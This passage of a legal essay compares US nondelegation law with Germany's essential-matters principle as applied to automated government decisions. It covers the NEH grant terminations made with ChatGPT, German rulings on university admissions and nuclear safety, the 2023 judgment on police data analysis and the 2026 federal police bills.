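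The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare projects with no evident connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, rejected the request. Fox then sent out termination notices with McDonald's typed signature, which Judge McMahon called "a fig leaf". McDonald had agreed to the use of his name and later testified that he had made the final decisions. McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why some grants were kept and others were terminated.

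Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, so the terminations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal authority of those who made them. The President's executive orders could not grant that power, because only Congress could. The result resembles the subdelegation rule from *U.S. Telecom*, but the unauthorized decision-makers were people, not ChatGPT. If McDonald had typed the same question into ChatGPT and chosen the grants himself, the official named by Congress would have made the decision, and this part of the ruling would have been much harder to reach.

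The terminations would still have faced the judge's other two objections. She held that the government had violated free speech by punishing projects for their perceived viewpoint, and equal protection by selecting them by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's classifications, but McMahon called the model its "chosen instrument". Fox had selected the model and written the question, and neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant.

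That reasoning makes officials responsible for what a model produces, but it does not settle whether they may let a model decide. An official who had no authority to leave a choice to software is still responsible for the consequences, just as an employer can be liable for a job that an unqualified worker should never have done. The ruling therefore gives only limited support to the view that, for purposes of delegation, AI is merely a tool.

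The evidence made a great difference in the NEH case. When McMahon first considered the case in 2025, she thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their *ultra vires* claim. The government had produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. She ordered a fuller search, which yielded about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs questioned the officials under oath. Justice Kagan had warned in *Consumers' Research* that a high approval rate does not show who is really deciding, but the emails and testimony in the NEH case did show this.

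The court ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and permanently barred it from enforcing the mass terminations, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. The trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but it gives them a detailed example of how to examine whether the official who signed a decision actually made it.

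### Why delegation claims are rare

Most of these disputes arose in states, where the federal nondelegation doctrine does not apply because Article I limits only what Congress may delegate. State constitutions impose their own limits on delegation, and some state courts enforce them more strictly than the Supreme Court enforces the federal rule. But due process applies to both federal and state governments, and a judge can enforce it without finding fault with the legislature.

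Even in federal cases, statutes pass the intelligible-principle test so easily that plaintiffs have little hope of winning on it. Courts also apply the test to the statute, while many plaintiffs object to conduct that the statute did not require. Congress did not tell anyone to sort humanities grants with a chatbot, and even a perfectly precise statute would not have stopped Fox from doing so. When an agency or an outsider introduces the software, the natural objection is that they exceeded the statute, not that Congress delegated too much power.

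Standing requirements further limit which challenges courts can hear. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In 2025, McMahon dismissed broader claims about program closures, staff cuts and the loss of future NEH funding, partly for lack of standing, but allowed people whose grants had been terminated to proceed. People whose benefits have been cut usually have standing, though a general objection to government by algorithm would not be enough. But those who lost benefits can also challenge a missing explanation or an unfair hearing, which a court can remedy without ruling on the statute.

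Winning a delegation claim could even harm people who depend on a benefit. If a court struck down Version A of the housing statute, a family the AI system had rejected would still get nothing, and everyone else would lose their support. The Idaho plaintiffs, by contrast, got their earlier budgets back while the case continued. The court also awarded them about $400,000 in legal fees under a federal civil-rights law, which made a long case easier to sustain.

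Unlike a person denied a benefit, a business facing a fine or a costly new rule could remove the burden by having the statute struck down. The challengers in *Schechter* and *Consumers' Research* wanted to escape obligations. If a serious nondelegation challenge to an AI system reaches the Supreme Court, it will therefore more likely come from a company the system regulates than from a family it denied housing.

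## How the German essential-matters principle works

The German essential-matters principle reserves certain questions for parliament, which has to answer them in the statute itself. A German court looks first at how strongly a decision affects people's rights, because that determines how much parliament must have settled. In the United States, by contrast, Congress may leave almost any question to an agency as long as it gives some guidance.

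### The constitutional basis

The Federal Constitutional Court (*Bundesverfassungsgericht*) developed the essential-matters principle from two parts of Article 20 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which does not mention the principle itself. Under Article 20(2), all state authority comes from the people. Parliament is the only state organ they elect directly, so it should make the most important decisions. Article 20(3) binds the executive to the law, which protects people only if the law is definite enough to constrain what the executive does. Article 28(1) extends these democratic and rule-of-law principles to the states (*Länder*), so the essential-matters principle also limits state parliaments.

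The doctrine builds on an older rule, the statutory reservation (*Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*), under which the state needs a statutory basis for certain actions, especially interfering with fundamental rights. *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre*, a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2015), reports that lawyers all accept this rule but disagree about its source. Some find it in Article 20(3), while others treat it as customary constitutional law.

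Article 80(1) allows one common form of delegation, in which a federal statute empowers the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue ordinances. These are binding rules much like US agency regulations, and the statute must specify their content, purpose and scope. If a law merely let a minister "regulate fireworks", for example, people would not know whether the minister could ban them or only require warning labels.

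This requirement resembles the intelligible-principle test, since both concern how clearly the legislature has instructed the recipient. The essential-matters principle goes further because it forbids parliament to delegate some decisions at all, however clear the instructions. The Court reads this principle together with the clarity requirement, so an authorization must be more precise if it permits a more serious interference with rights.

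### Whether a statute is needed, and how detailed it must be

The statutory reservation originally determined only whether the executive needed a statute to act. Parliament could meet that requirement with a statute that had almost no content and left the real decision to the executive. The essential-matters principle therefore also determines how much parliament must decide in the statute, and the Court uses similar criteria for both questions.

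A case about school pupils illustrates the second question. Expelling a pupil is a severe measure, especially if it shuts the pupil out of a whole type of school. The Court held that a law could not only name expulsion as a subject for an ordinance and leave all the conditions to the ministry. Making a pupil repeat a year is much less severe, so the ministry could set the conditions for that. The Court added that parliament would be overwhelmed if it had to write the rules on repeating a year, because the subject is so varied.

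The severity of the interference matters most, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste list other factors. A matter is more likely to be essential if it affects many people, has long-lasting effects or costs a great deal. It is less likely to be essential if the facts change quickly, or if the decision depends on technical knowledge that members of parliament lack.

### Doctors and university places, 1972

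Two decisions from 1972 established much of the doctrine, and both concerned bodies that made rules for outsiders. In the first, decided on May 9, medical chambers, through which German doctors govern their own profession, had written the rules on who could practice as a specialist. The Court accepted that a profession may manage its own affairs but held that the legislature must make the rules that affect other people's choice of occupation. The chambers could settle technical details at most.

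That July, the doctors' journal *Rheinisches Ärzteblatt* reported that the Court had called on the state legislatures to regulate the "status-forming" norms, and expressed fear of a considerable intrusion on the chambers' self-government. The Court's concern resembles the one behind the US coal case *Carter Coal*, but the German ruling does not depend on the chambers being private. The Court applied the same reasoning to public universities ten weeks after that ruling.

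That second decision, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *numerus clausus I* (1972), arose from a shortage of places to study medicine. In the winter of 1970–71, German universities admitted about 3,000 of some 11,000 applicants. Hamburg had 38 places for 2,575 applicants. The city-state's University Act allowed limits on admission where capacity required them, but its only requirement for choosing students was that the admission regulations include "provisions on the selection". The university set the criteria itself. It allocated 60 percent of places mainly by school grades and 40 percent by how long ago applicants had finished school, and it improved the grades of applicants who had taken their final exams in Hamburg by half a point.

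The Court held that the legislature must itself decide at least which types of selection criteria apply and how they rank. It called Hamburg's provision a blanket authorization. Choosing among qualified applicants distributes "life chances", since a person who cannot study medicine cannot become a doctor. The university was also poorly placed to make the choices that were unrelated to teaching, such as whether military service should improve an applicant's chances.

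The Hamburg case also matters for welfare programs, because a university place is a benefit the state provides. The statutory reservation traditionally applied to interference with liberty and property, and the Court did not decide whether it covers public benefits in general. The Court required a statute here because applicants could not exercise their right to choose an occupation without a university place. A legislature therefore cannot avoid the doctrine merely because it is granting a benefit.

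The Court was more lenient about how universities calculated their capacity. It considered this essential too, because an underestimate would exclude students the university had room for. But nobody had yet developed a reliable method that a legislature could enact. The Court accepted vague terms for the time being, partly because a university had to justify its figures, a state authority had to check them, and the administrative courts could review the result. Good procedure can therefore make up for some vagueness while knowledge is still developing. This reasoning did not excuse the selection rules, because legislators needed no new research to decide whether grades should count more than waiting time.

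### Sex education, 1977

In 1977, the Court applied the principle to the content of school lessons. It held that the legislature must itself decide whether to introduce sex education, but need not do so if schools only teach biological and other facts. According to a paper from the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, a state parliament, the Court reasoned that democracy and the rule of law require the legislature to make the essential decisions in areas that affect fundamental rights, and that sex education strongly affects parents' right to bring up their children.

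The distinction between values and facts is useful for thinking about software. Parliament does not have to approve every fact that a public body relies on, but it must make the value judgments that significantly affect people's rights. The distinction does not settle who should make decisions that combine the two, such as how safe a nuclear reactor has to be.

### Kalkar and the open safety standard, 1978

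In December 1972, the authorities granted a first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar called a fast breeder, a new type that produces plutonium. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The higher administrative court in Münster thought the consequences of this technology were too grave to be authorized by an old, general statute. According to the abstract of *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the court ruled in August 1977 that section 7 was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders. Only the Federal Constitutional Court could settle the question, so the Münster judges referred it there.

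The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The judges agreed that the choice whether to use nuclear power was essential because it had far-reaching effects on people's freedom and living conditions. But parliament had made that choice in the Act, which covered fast breeder reactors. Parliament did not have to decide separately on each type of reactor.

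The farmer's safety depended on a much vaguer provision. An operator could get a license only by taking every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Court compared three ways to write such a standard:

- **Generally recognized technical rules.** Judges can find out what most practitioners accept, but that lags behind new developments.
- **The state of the art.** This keeps up better, but officials and courts have more trouble establishing what it is.
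- **The state of science and technology.** This demands the most up-to-date precautions and is the hardest to apply.

Parliament had chosen the last of these. The Court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", since a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date and could leave people less safe. The statute also accepted some remaining risk, because nobody can rule out an accident with certainty. Officials could decide how much risk was acceptable, but the graver the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be.

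The Court also rejected the idea that parliament must make every important decision. The Basic Law, for instance, gives the chancellor the power to set general policy, and the executive is better equipped to keep reassessing technical risks. But parliament must still monitor new developments, and the Constitution may oblige it to reconsider its original decision if they cast doubt on it.

*Kalkar* is the best precedent for a government that wants to give an AI system an open-ended goal, but its reasoning covers only some goals. Engineers can investigate whether a cooling system meets the current state of science, and an opponent can challenge their answer with evidence. The Atomic Energy Act also required officials to aim for the best possible protection, and it left open mainly how to achieve a level of safety that parliament had described. But a statute that requires software to "reduce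 hardship" leaves open a value judgment that science cannot settle.

### Political controversy and the spelling reform, 1998

In the 1990s, German education ministers introduced unpopular new spelling rules in schools without a specific act of parliament. Parents in Schleswig-Holstein complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which unanimously rejected their complaint in July 1998, according to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag.

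The Court held that political controversy alone does not make a matter essential. Apart from changes to the letter ß, the reform affected only about 0.5 percent of the vocabulary. Parents and children could still read each other's writing, and schools would not count the old spellings as mistakes until at least the end of July 2005. The reform therefore affected people's rights too little to require its own statute, and the state's general school law was sufficient.

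Several German commentators reject the Court's view that political controversy does not make a matter essential, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste note. They have a point, because parliament exists to debate contested questions in public. But if controversy were enough, opponents could turn a minor rule into a constitutional question by campaigning loudly against it. More worryingly, a change can be essential under the Court's approach even if hardly anyone notices it, and a new method for ranking benefit applicants may well attract less attention than a reform of German spelling.

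### Medical admissions again, 2017

Places to study medicine remained scarce. In the winter of 2014–15, 42,999 people applied for 9,001 places. After setting aside some places for special groups, the system gave 20 percent of the rest to applicants with the best grades in the *Abitur*, the school-leaving exam, and another 20 percent to those who had waited longest, which by then meant a wait of seven and a half years. Universities filled the remaining 60 percent themselves.

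The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 19 December 2017* (2017) found parts of this system unconstitutional. The legislature must define the selection criteria "as regards their nature", and it may not give universities an "autonomous right to invent criteria". The court accepted the closed lists of criteria in most states' laws but rejected the provisions in Bavaria and Hamburg that let universities add their own. The ruling was Hamburg's second defeat on the same subject in 45 years.

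Universities could still choose criteria from the statutory list and work out the details, because they know what their courses demand and Article 5(3) protects academic freedom. They could also hold their own tests and interviews, but the law had to require these to be standardized, structured and limited to assessing aptitude for the course. Existing laws lacked this requirement, so they were unconstitutional on this point too. The Court left open whether universities might have more freedom in small, specialized programs than in a mass program like medicine.

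Predictive accuracy was a separate issue in the judgment. The selection criteria as a whole had to predict aptitude well enough, and the legislature could not rely exclusively on a criterion that predicted it poorly. The experts told the Court that *Abitur* grades predict success in the early, theoretical part of medical studies better than in the later, clinical part. But the Bavarian and Hamburg laws would have failed even if the universities' own criteria had been excellent, because universities had no authority to create selection criteria.

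### Why a self-learning system resembles those universities

Suppose a university trained a model on the records of former students to predict who would complete a medical degree. The model might predict that people who apply early, or who come from certain postal codes, are more likely to finish. The university could not have added either criterion to its admission rules in 2017, because neither was on a statutory list. It would be strange if the university could use the same criteria through a model.

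The case for letting software choose the criteria is in some respects weaker than the case for letting universities do so. Universities had to write any new criterion into a bylaw, where applicants could read it and judges could review it, while a model may apply one that nobody knows about. Universities could also justify their role by appealing to academic freedom and their experience as teachers, which a software supplier cannot do.

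A criterion that affects 43,000 people in the same way has much the same effect as a rule, and the Arkansas judge treated the state's home-care algorithm that way too. A government could reply that the 2017 ruling concerned bodies that make general rules, whereas software decides individual cases, and that caseworkers with discretion also consider facts that no statute lists. This difference is real, but it is smaller when one model ranks every applicant.

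The law is less clear if the legislature lists all the permitted data and lets the model learn only how much each item counts. The 2017 ruling supports the government, because it let universities choose from a list and specify the criteria on it. But the 1972 ruling required the legislature to determine how the criteria rank, and learned weights are a ranking. A model can also combine permitted facts into something that parliament never listed. For instance, an applicant's school may reveal roughly where the applicant lives, even if the law excludes addresses. A careful legislature would therefore at least set the order of the main criteria and limit how far the model may depart from it.

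Version A of the housing statute has the same gap as Hamburg's law of 1969, because it orders a selection without naming any criteria. Version B ranks its criteria and excludes all others, which makes it the kind of closed list that Bavaria and Hamburg lacked. The analogy is imperfect because housing support does not control access to a profession, and a court would first have to decide how strongly it affects fundamental rights.

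The Court has since applied the doctrine directly to software, in a 2023 judgment on police data analysis. Singelnstein (2024) relies on that judgment in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, a complaint against Hesse's revised law. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act is the main provision on a separate question, whether a human must take part in a decision.

### Whether "essential" is circular

The essential-matters principle requires parliament to decide whatever is essential. If "essential" just means important enough that parliament must decide it, the rule is circular, and in practice the Constitutional Court determines which matters are essential.

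The case law gives this objection some support. German courts have treated the choice of a compulsory foreign language and the reform of the upper years of secondary school as essential, but not new spelling rules or the conditions for repeating a year. Few people could have predicted all four results from the word "essential". The Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) describe the doctrine's reach as an unsolved legal problem and conclude that no clear criteria exist for what parliament must regulate itself.

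Defenders can answer that the Court measures importance by the effect on fundamental rights. Expulsion restricts a pupil's education more than repeating a year does, and we can see this without knowing which body should make the rules. This answers the charge of circularity but does not make the results predictable. Judges still have to decide how severe a restriction must be before parliament has to make the rules itself, and they also consider how quickly the facts change and how much parliament can handle.

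Another reply is that a doctrine covering both schools and nuclear reactors has to be flexible, and that lawyers can compare a new case with earlier ones in the same field. This comparison works well for university admissions, where the 2017 ruling largely follows the one from 1972, but less well for a new technology with few precedents. A cautious parliament can put more detail into the statute, but *Kalkar* shows that rigid detail can leave people less well protected.

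The US test has the same weakness, since it also depends on a question of degree. German judges have been more willing to answer that question themselves than American judges, who have usually left it to Congress.

### How the doctrine differs from the US test

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the limit | Congress grants power; a larger power needs more guidance | The matter is essential, above all for fundamental rights |
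| What the statute must contain | A policy and boundaries that courts can apply | The essential decisions themselves, such as the types of selection criteria |
| How often laws fall | Twice in the Supreme Court, both in 1935 | Repeatedly, including Hamburg's admission rules in 1972 and 2017 |

The American and German triggers differ most for decisions that matter greatly to individuals but little nationally. A rule on which few hundred people may study medicine would not rank high on the sliding scale from *Whitman*, but it can decide the course of someone's life. The major questions doctrine also depends partly on political significance, which the German Court does not consider enough to make a matter essential. Congress can satisfy that doctrine by delegating clearly, but a German parliament cannot delegate an essential decision, however clear the wording.

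US and German law require quite similar levels of detail in statutes on technical regulation. A US court would very likely accept the safety standard from *Kalkar*, just as the Supreme Court accepted the air-quality standard in *Whitman*. In both systems, the recipient of a power also cannot supply what the legislature left out. In Germany, for example, the universities' own criteria did not save the Bavarian and Hamburg laws.

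The two doctrines differ much more when the state distributes something scarce. In the US, "public interest" was enough guidance for the FCC to choose who could use a limited number of radio frequencies. A German legislature has to name the types of criteria if the choice determines who can enter a profession. Justice Gorsuch's test from *Gundy* is closer to the German position, but he tied it to rules for private conduct, whereas the German Court has applied its doctrine to benefits since 1972.

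German courts strike down laws under the essential-matters principle more often than American courts do under the nondelegation doctrine, partly because the German principle demands more. It also binds the state parliaments, which make most of the law on schools and universities, while the US doctrine binds only Congress. German judges can also leave an unconstitutional law in force temporarily. In 1972 the Federal Constitutional Court let Hamburg keep using its university selection rules until the summer semester of 1973 at the latest, and in 2017 it gave legislatures until the end of 2019 to write new ones, so students could still enroll in the meantime. In the US, a ruling against a benefits statute might end the benefits at once, which gives judges a stronger reason to find an intelligible principle in the text.

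## What German parliaments must decide themselves about automated analysis

*Automated data analysis*, the Federal Constitutional Court's (Bundesverfassungsgericht) judgment of February 16, 2023, is the leading German ruling on software and the limits of delegation. The court struck down parts of two state police laws that gave officers a powerful analysis tool with hardly any limits on its use. It also explained, in unusual detail, which limits a parliament must write into such a law itself.

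### The police laws in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 Hesse bought the program Gotham from the US company Palantir and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later the state's parliament passed a law for it, section 25a of the police act. According to the official explanation of the law, the police kept information in separate systems that did not work together, so valuable clues went unnoticed. The explanation also referred to the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed serious problems with the flow of information.

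The platform copied data automatically from three police databases. One of them, the case-management system, also covered witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. Officers could add data from seized phones and records of who had called whom. About 2,100 people had access to the platform, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these cases the police were averting a danger, and in the rest they were trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen.

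Hamburg passed an almost identical law in 2019 but never used it. Both laws allowed precautionary analysis in "justified individual cases" to prevent crimes on a statutory list. Neither law specified which data the police could analyze or by what methods.

The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over what others do with their personal data. The Court derives this right from the constitutional guarantees of personal freedom and human dignity.

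### The holding and the interim order

The Court held that precautionary analysis under both laws violated this right. It found the complaints about the power to avert dangers inadmissible, so that power stayed in force. The ruling therefore affected about six in seven uses of Hesse's platform.

Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until September 30, 2023, at the latest, on these conditions:

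- Specific facts had to suggest that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime.
- The circumstances had to make similar crimes likely, and those crimes had to threaten people's lives or physical safety, or the security of the state.
- Officers had to confirm in writing that these conditions were met and that the data they used were suitable.
- They could not use data from bugged homes, hacked devices, tapped phones, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources.

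The conditions did not bind the state parliament when it wrote a new law (Bundesverfassungsgericht press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

### Why the police need a reason to analyze data they already have

Hesse's police had collected the data lawfully, so it is not obvious why analyzing them should need a separate justification. The Court acknowledged that detectives have always combined old information with new. Such reuse is governed by an older rule, purpose limitation, under which an authority may generally reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a different purpose, it needs a separate statutory basis. If it obtained the data by intrusive means, the new purpose must also be important enough to have justified collecting them again by comparable means.

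But the Court developed this rule when people did most of the work by hand, which limited how much they could find out. Police analysis software is meant to remove that limit. The Court considered this a legitimate aim and accepted that the software helps to prevent crime in ways that milder methods cannot. The software can also build profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no detective could have assembled by hand. The Court therefore treated the analysis as an interference with people's rights separate from the original collection of the data.

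The Court still had to weigh the benefit for public safety against the intrusion. It could not do this once for all software, because a program that looks up a license plate intrudes much less than one that predicts who will become violent.

### What makes an analysis more intrusive

An automated analysis interferes more seriously with people's rights as the amount of data grows, and especially if it covers people who have given the police no reason for suspicion. A single request for the phones active in a radio cell produced about 100,000 pieces of data. Hesse's interior ministry told the Court that nobody in the case-management system was "uninvolved", because being entered in the system made a person involved. By that standard, the police could analyse data about someone who witnessed a car accident in order to prevent crime.

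A parliament can reduce the intrusion, for example by excluding data from intelligence services or social networks, leaving out biometric data, restricting the analysis to suspects and their close contacts, setting dates for deletion, or requiring officers to add files by hand for each search.

The severity of the intrusion also depends on the method of analysis. In the mildest form, an officer enters a name and the program lists the records that contain it. The intrusion becomes more serious the less the officer needs to know before searching. In an open search, the program looks for statistical anomalies without starting from a known person or event, so people can come under suspicion because they fit a pattern. The Court was most concerned about software that evaluates individuals, for example by estimating how dangerous someone is. A search for dangerous places is generally less intrusive.

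Self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive because they refine the profiles that officers use, or create new ones, and then combine them further. Citing an EU judgment on airline passenger data, the Court warned that such systems can move increasingly far from what people programmed. If nobody can trace how the software reached a result, the person affected cannot challenge an error and a supervisor cannot correct it. The Court also mentioned discrimination and the risk that private or foreign suppliers might manipulate data undetected. It allowed police to use these systems only with special procedural safeguards. It added that a program with fixed rules can also be too complex for its users to check.

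Hesse and Hamburg replied that the police did not intend to use such methods, and that the technology could not yet do everything the complainants feared. The Court considered neither point relevant, because it judges a law by the interferences it permits. Hamburg's parliament had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" in its law to signal that self-learning algorithms were not allowed, but the judges could see no real difference between the two words.

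This part of the judgment matters for AI because software improves while a statute's text does not change. A law from 2019 that permits "automated analysis" without restriction also covers whatever a program can do in 2026. A parliament that writes a vague law must therefore justify the most intrusive use its wording allows, even one its members could not have imagined.

### How the conditions rise with the intrusion

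| What the law allows | What it must require before the police may act |
|---|---|
| Serious interference, such as detailed profiles of individuals | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
| Less serious interference, because the law restricts data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold |
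| Only what officers could realistically have found out without automation, though more slowly, or only dangerous places | Possibly no more than compliance with purpose limitation |

An "identifiable danger" (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) requires facts that indicate at least what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and which people will be involved. If a gang has broken into three jewelry shops, general experience that burglars tend to strike again is not enough, but a message in which two known members discuss a date for the next break-in might be. The danger would also have to threaten a sufficiently important interest, and for the most intrusive methods, preventing ordinary thefts is not important enough.

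Hesse's police said they analyzed data only after a crime, or on suspicion of one, and then predicted whether similar crimes would follow. At the hearing, it emerged that for some types of crime they always assumed they would. The Court thought this practice could be a starting point for a narrower law. But the practice did not make the existing law constitutional, partly because the statute did not mention it and partly because it did not require an identifiable danger.

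Parliaments can therefore let the police use broad methods of analysis under strict conditions, or limited methods under looser ones. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed broad methods under loose conditions.

### What the statute must settle and what officials may add

A parliament that wants the police to analyze data before there is an identifiable danger must make the analysis less intrusive, and it has to do the essential part of this in the statute. The statute must:

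- specify which datasets may go into the platform and how far this may happen automatically;
- keep out data from bugged homes and hacked devices;
- set basic limits on how much the software may do without a person;
- explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

If parliament relies on other restrictions to justify a lower threshold, it must also write their basic content into the law. Examples are a rule that every search must start from a specific search term, or a ban on software that rates how dangerous people are. The police cannot make up for a missing restriction by configuring the platform cautiously, just as a US agency cannot do so under *Whitman*.

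The German rule leaves officials more room than that comparison suggests. The Court acknowledged that these rules are technical and need frequent updates. The same concern had already led it to accept an open safety standard in *Kalkar*. If detailed legislation is not feasible, parliament may authorize the administration to add organizational and technical rules. The statute must then require officials to set out their criteria in general form, document them reliably and publish them.

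The Court gave a practical reason for insisting on publication. A vague statute usually becomes clearer as people sue and courts interpret it. But people whose data the police analyze in secret rarely find out and sue, so the law stays vague. Published criteria at least allow data protection officers to check what the police are doing.

For example, a parliament could decide that only data about suspects and their close contacts may enter the platform. The interior ministry could then publish a rule on how the database labels these people and how the program filters out everyone else. If the statute did not restrict the data at all, even a filter that worked perfectly would not lower the constitutional requirements. The 2017 ruling on medical admissions divided responsibility similarly.

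The Court based these duties on the statutory reservation and on the requirement that laws be clear and specific. The essential-matters principle underlies them, since parliament must settle the "essential aspects" of any restriction it relies on.

### Questions the Court left open

The Court did not decide what safeguards AI requires, because most of the complaints were inadmissible. It only suggested, for instance, that a statute might have to require the state to monitor the software's performance over time, because complex matching produces particular errors. The Court was more definite that officers must give written reasons for including datasets and that there must be effective oversight, possibly through random checks.

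The Court also left open whether parliament must limit data and methods if the law already requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. The explicit ban on self-learning systems applies to laws that allow analysis before such a danger is identifiable. If the law does require that danger, a legislature might be able to authorize a self-learning system without describing it in any detail. The Court's demand for special safeguards in all police work makes this doubtful, but the Court did not specify how much of those safeguards the statute must contain.

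EU law now adds its own requirements. According to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer 2026), police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, while many of the constitutional limits are still unclear.

### New laws and new complaints

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) describes a wave of new state and federal laws and bills after the ruling, including in states that the judgment did not concern. In Bäuerle's account, the ruling follows a pattern of nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security agencies' use of information, in which the Court asked for improvements instead of rejecting a measure entirely. A government can therefore reasonably expect another chance if its first law fails.

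People have filed constitutional complaints against two of the new laws. Singelnstein's 2024 complaint concerns Hesse's revised law. A July 2025 complaint, published by the civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), challenges Article 61a of Bavaria's police act and cites the essential-matters principle by name. The Court had published no ruling on either complaint by early December 2026, so its 2023 judgment is still its main statement on automated police analysis.

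The federal government presented its own package of bills on April 29, 2026, according to a Bundestag paper. The main police bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to pool and analyze data. Its companion, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren*, contains a similar power for countering international terrorism. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) would let investigators use platforms for such analysis to solve crimes.

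As introduced, the two main bills set quite different limits on the software:

| | Police bill (section 9b) | Criminal procedure bill (section 98e) |
|---|---|---|
| When the police may use it | On suspicion of a listed serious crime, or if facts suggest that a person will soon commit one | On suspicion of a listed serious crime |
| How an analysis starts | The BKA's president, a deputy or an employee qualified as a judge orders it | Someone starts it by hand, with search terms from the facts of the case |
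| What the software may do | Find, classify and weigh connections, and run statistics | The same, but only to prepare data for officials' own assessment |
| Self-learning systems | Not mentioned for analysis; a separate provision allows the BKA to train them | Not mentioned |

The criminal procedure bill follows the Court's concerns about methods fairly closely. It requires case-related search terms, which rules out a completely open search, and the software may not replace an official's judgment. The police bill contains neither restriction and describes its powers as neutral toward technologies and products. Neutral wording makes a law last longer, but under the 2023 judgment it also makes the interference more severe, because a court must consider every method the wording covers.

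The police bill compensates for this with a stricter threshold for preventing crime. Its wording on future crimes closely follows the Court's definition of an identifiable danger, and the bill protects only weighty interests such as life and liberty. The bill may therefore not have to exclude self-learning systems. But its drafters are relying on a point that the Court expressly left open, and a court could later find that the bill does not specify methods in enough detail.

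Neither bill allows a decision that seriously disadvantages someone to rest on the analysis alone. Both also forbid using discriminatory algorithms or letting them develop (roughly the meaning of "*herausgebildet*" in the German text). The ban on letting them develop makes most sense for software that can change itself, so the drafters probably expected the police to use self-learning systems, even though the provisions on analysis don't mention them.

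The police bill is more explicit about training. The BKA could use personal data to develop and train self-learning systems if it needed unaltered data or could not anonymize the data with reasonable effort. It could also send the data to private companies for this purpose. The bill excludes data from bugged homes and hacked devices. These rules govern the data used to train a model but, apart from the ban on discrimination, not the criteria the finished model may apply to people, which are the main subject of the essential-matters principle.

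The Bundestag first debated the proposals on July 8, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). At a committee hearing on September 21, experts' views on three government bills ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Four days later, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved a separate law on the powers of the Federal Police, Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports. The Bundestag's interior committee had recommended that this law also let the Federal Police use software to detect dangers automatically in video recordings.

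### The dispute over the federal bills

The case for the bills is largely practical. Investigators now have to check a piece of data against many files one by one, which takes staff and can lead to copying errors. In a comment on the justice ministry's earlier draft, the detectives' union BDK (2026) argued that software can search by several criteria at once and reveal complicated connections, which is especially important when a situation is changing fast. The union also welcomed a separate statutory basis for these tools. The 2023 judgment partly supports this case, since the Court accepted both the purpose of the software and the need for it.

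Critics object to how easily the police could use automated analysis. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) called most of the justice ministry's draft unconstitutional. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, considers the thresholds in the criminal procedure bill too low and criticizes the bill for not requiring a judge's order. The Court did not settle in 2023 whether a judge's order is necessary, because it did not examine procedural safeguards. In support of higher thresholds, the critics can cite the interim order for Hesse, which required suspicion of a crime from a narrower list. The comparison is limited, because that order concerned the prevention of future crimes and Brüning's criticism concerns the investigation of past ones.

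Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently pooling the files of suspects, victims and witnesses is a serious interference even before anyone runs a search, and that laws without storage limits are unconstitutional for that reason alone. This goes further than the 2023 judgment, in which the Court generally treated deletion periods as one of several ways to reduce the intrusion and required them only for large quantities of phone traffic data. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, make a criticism that is harder to answer: the Court gave legislatures a detailed list of ways to make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing the datasets carefully, and legislatures have hardly used it.

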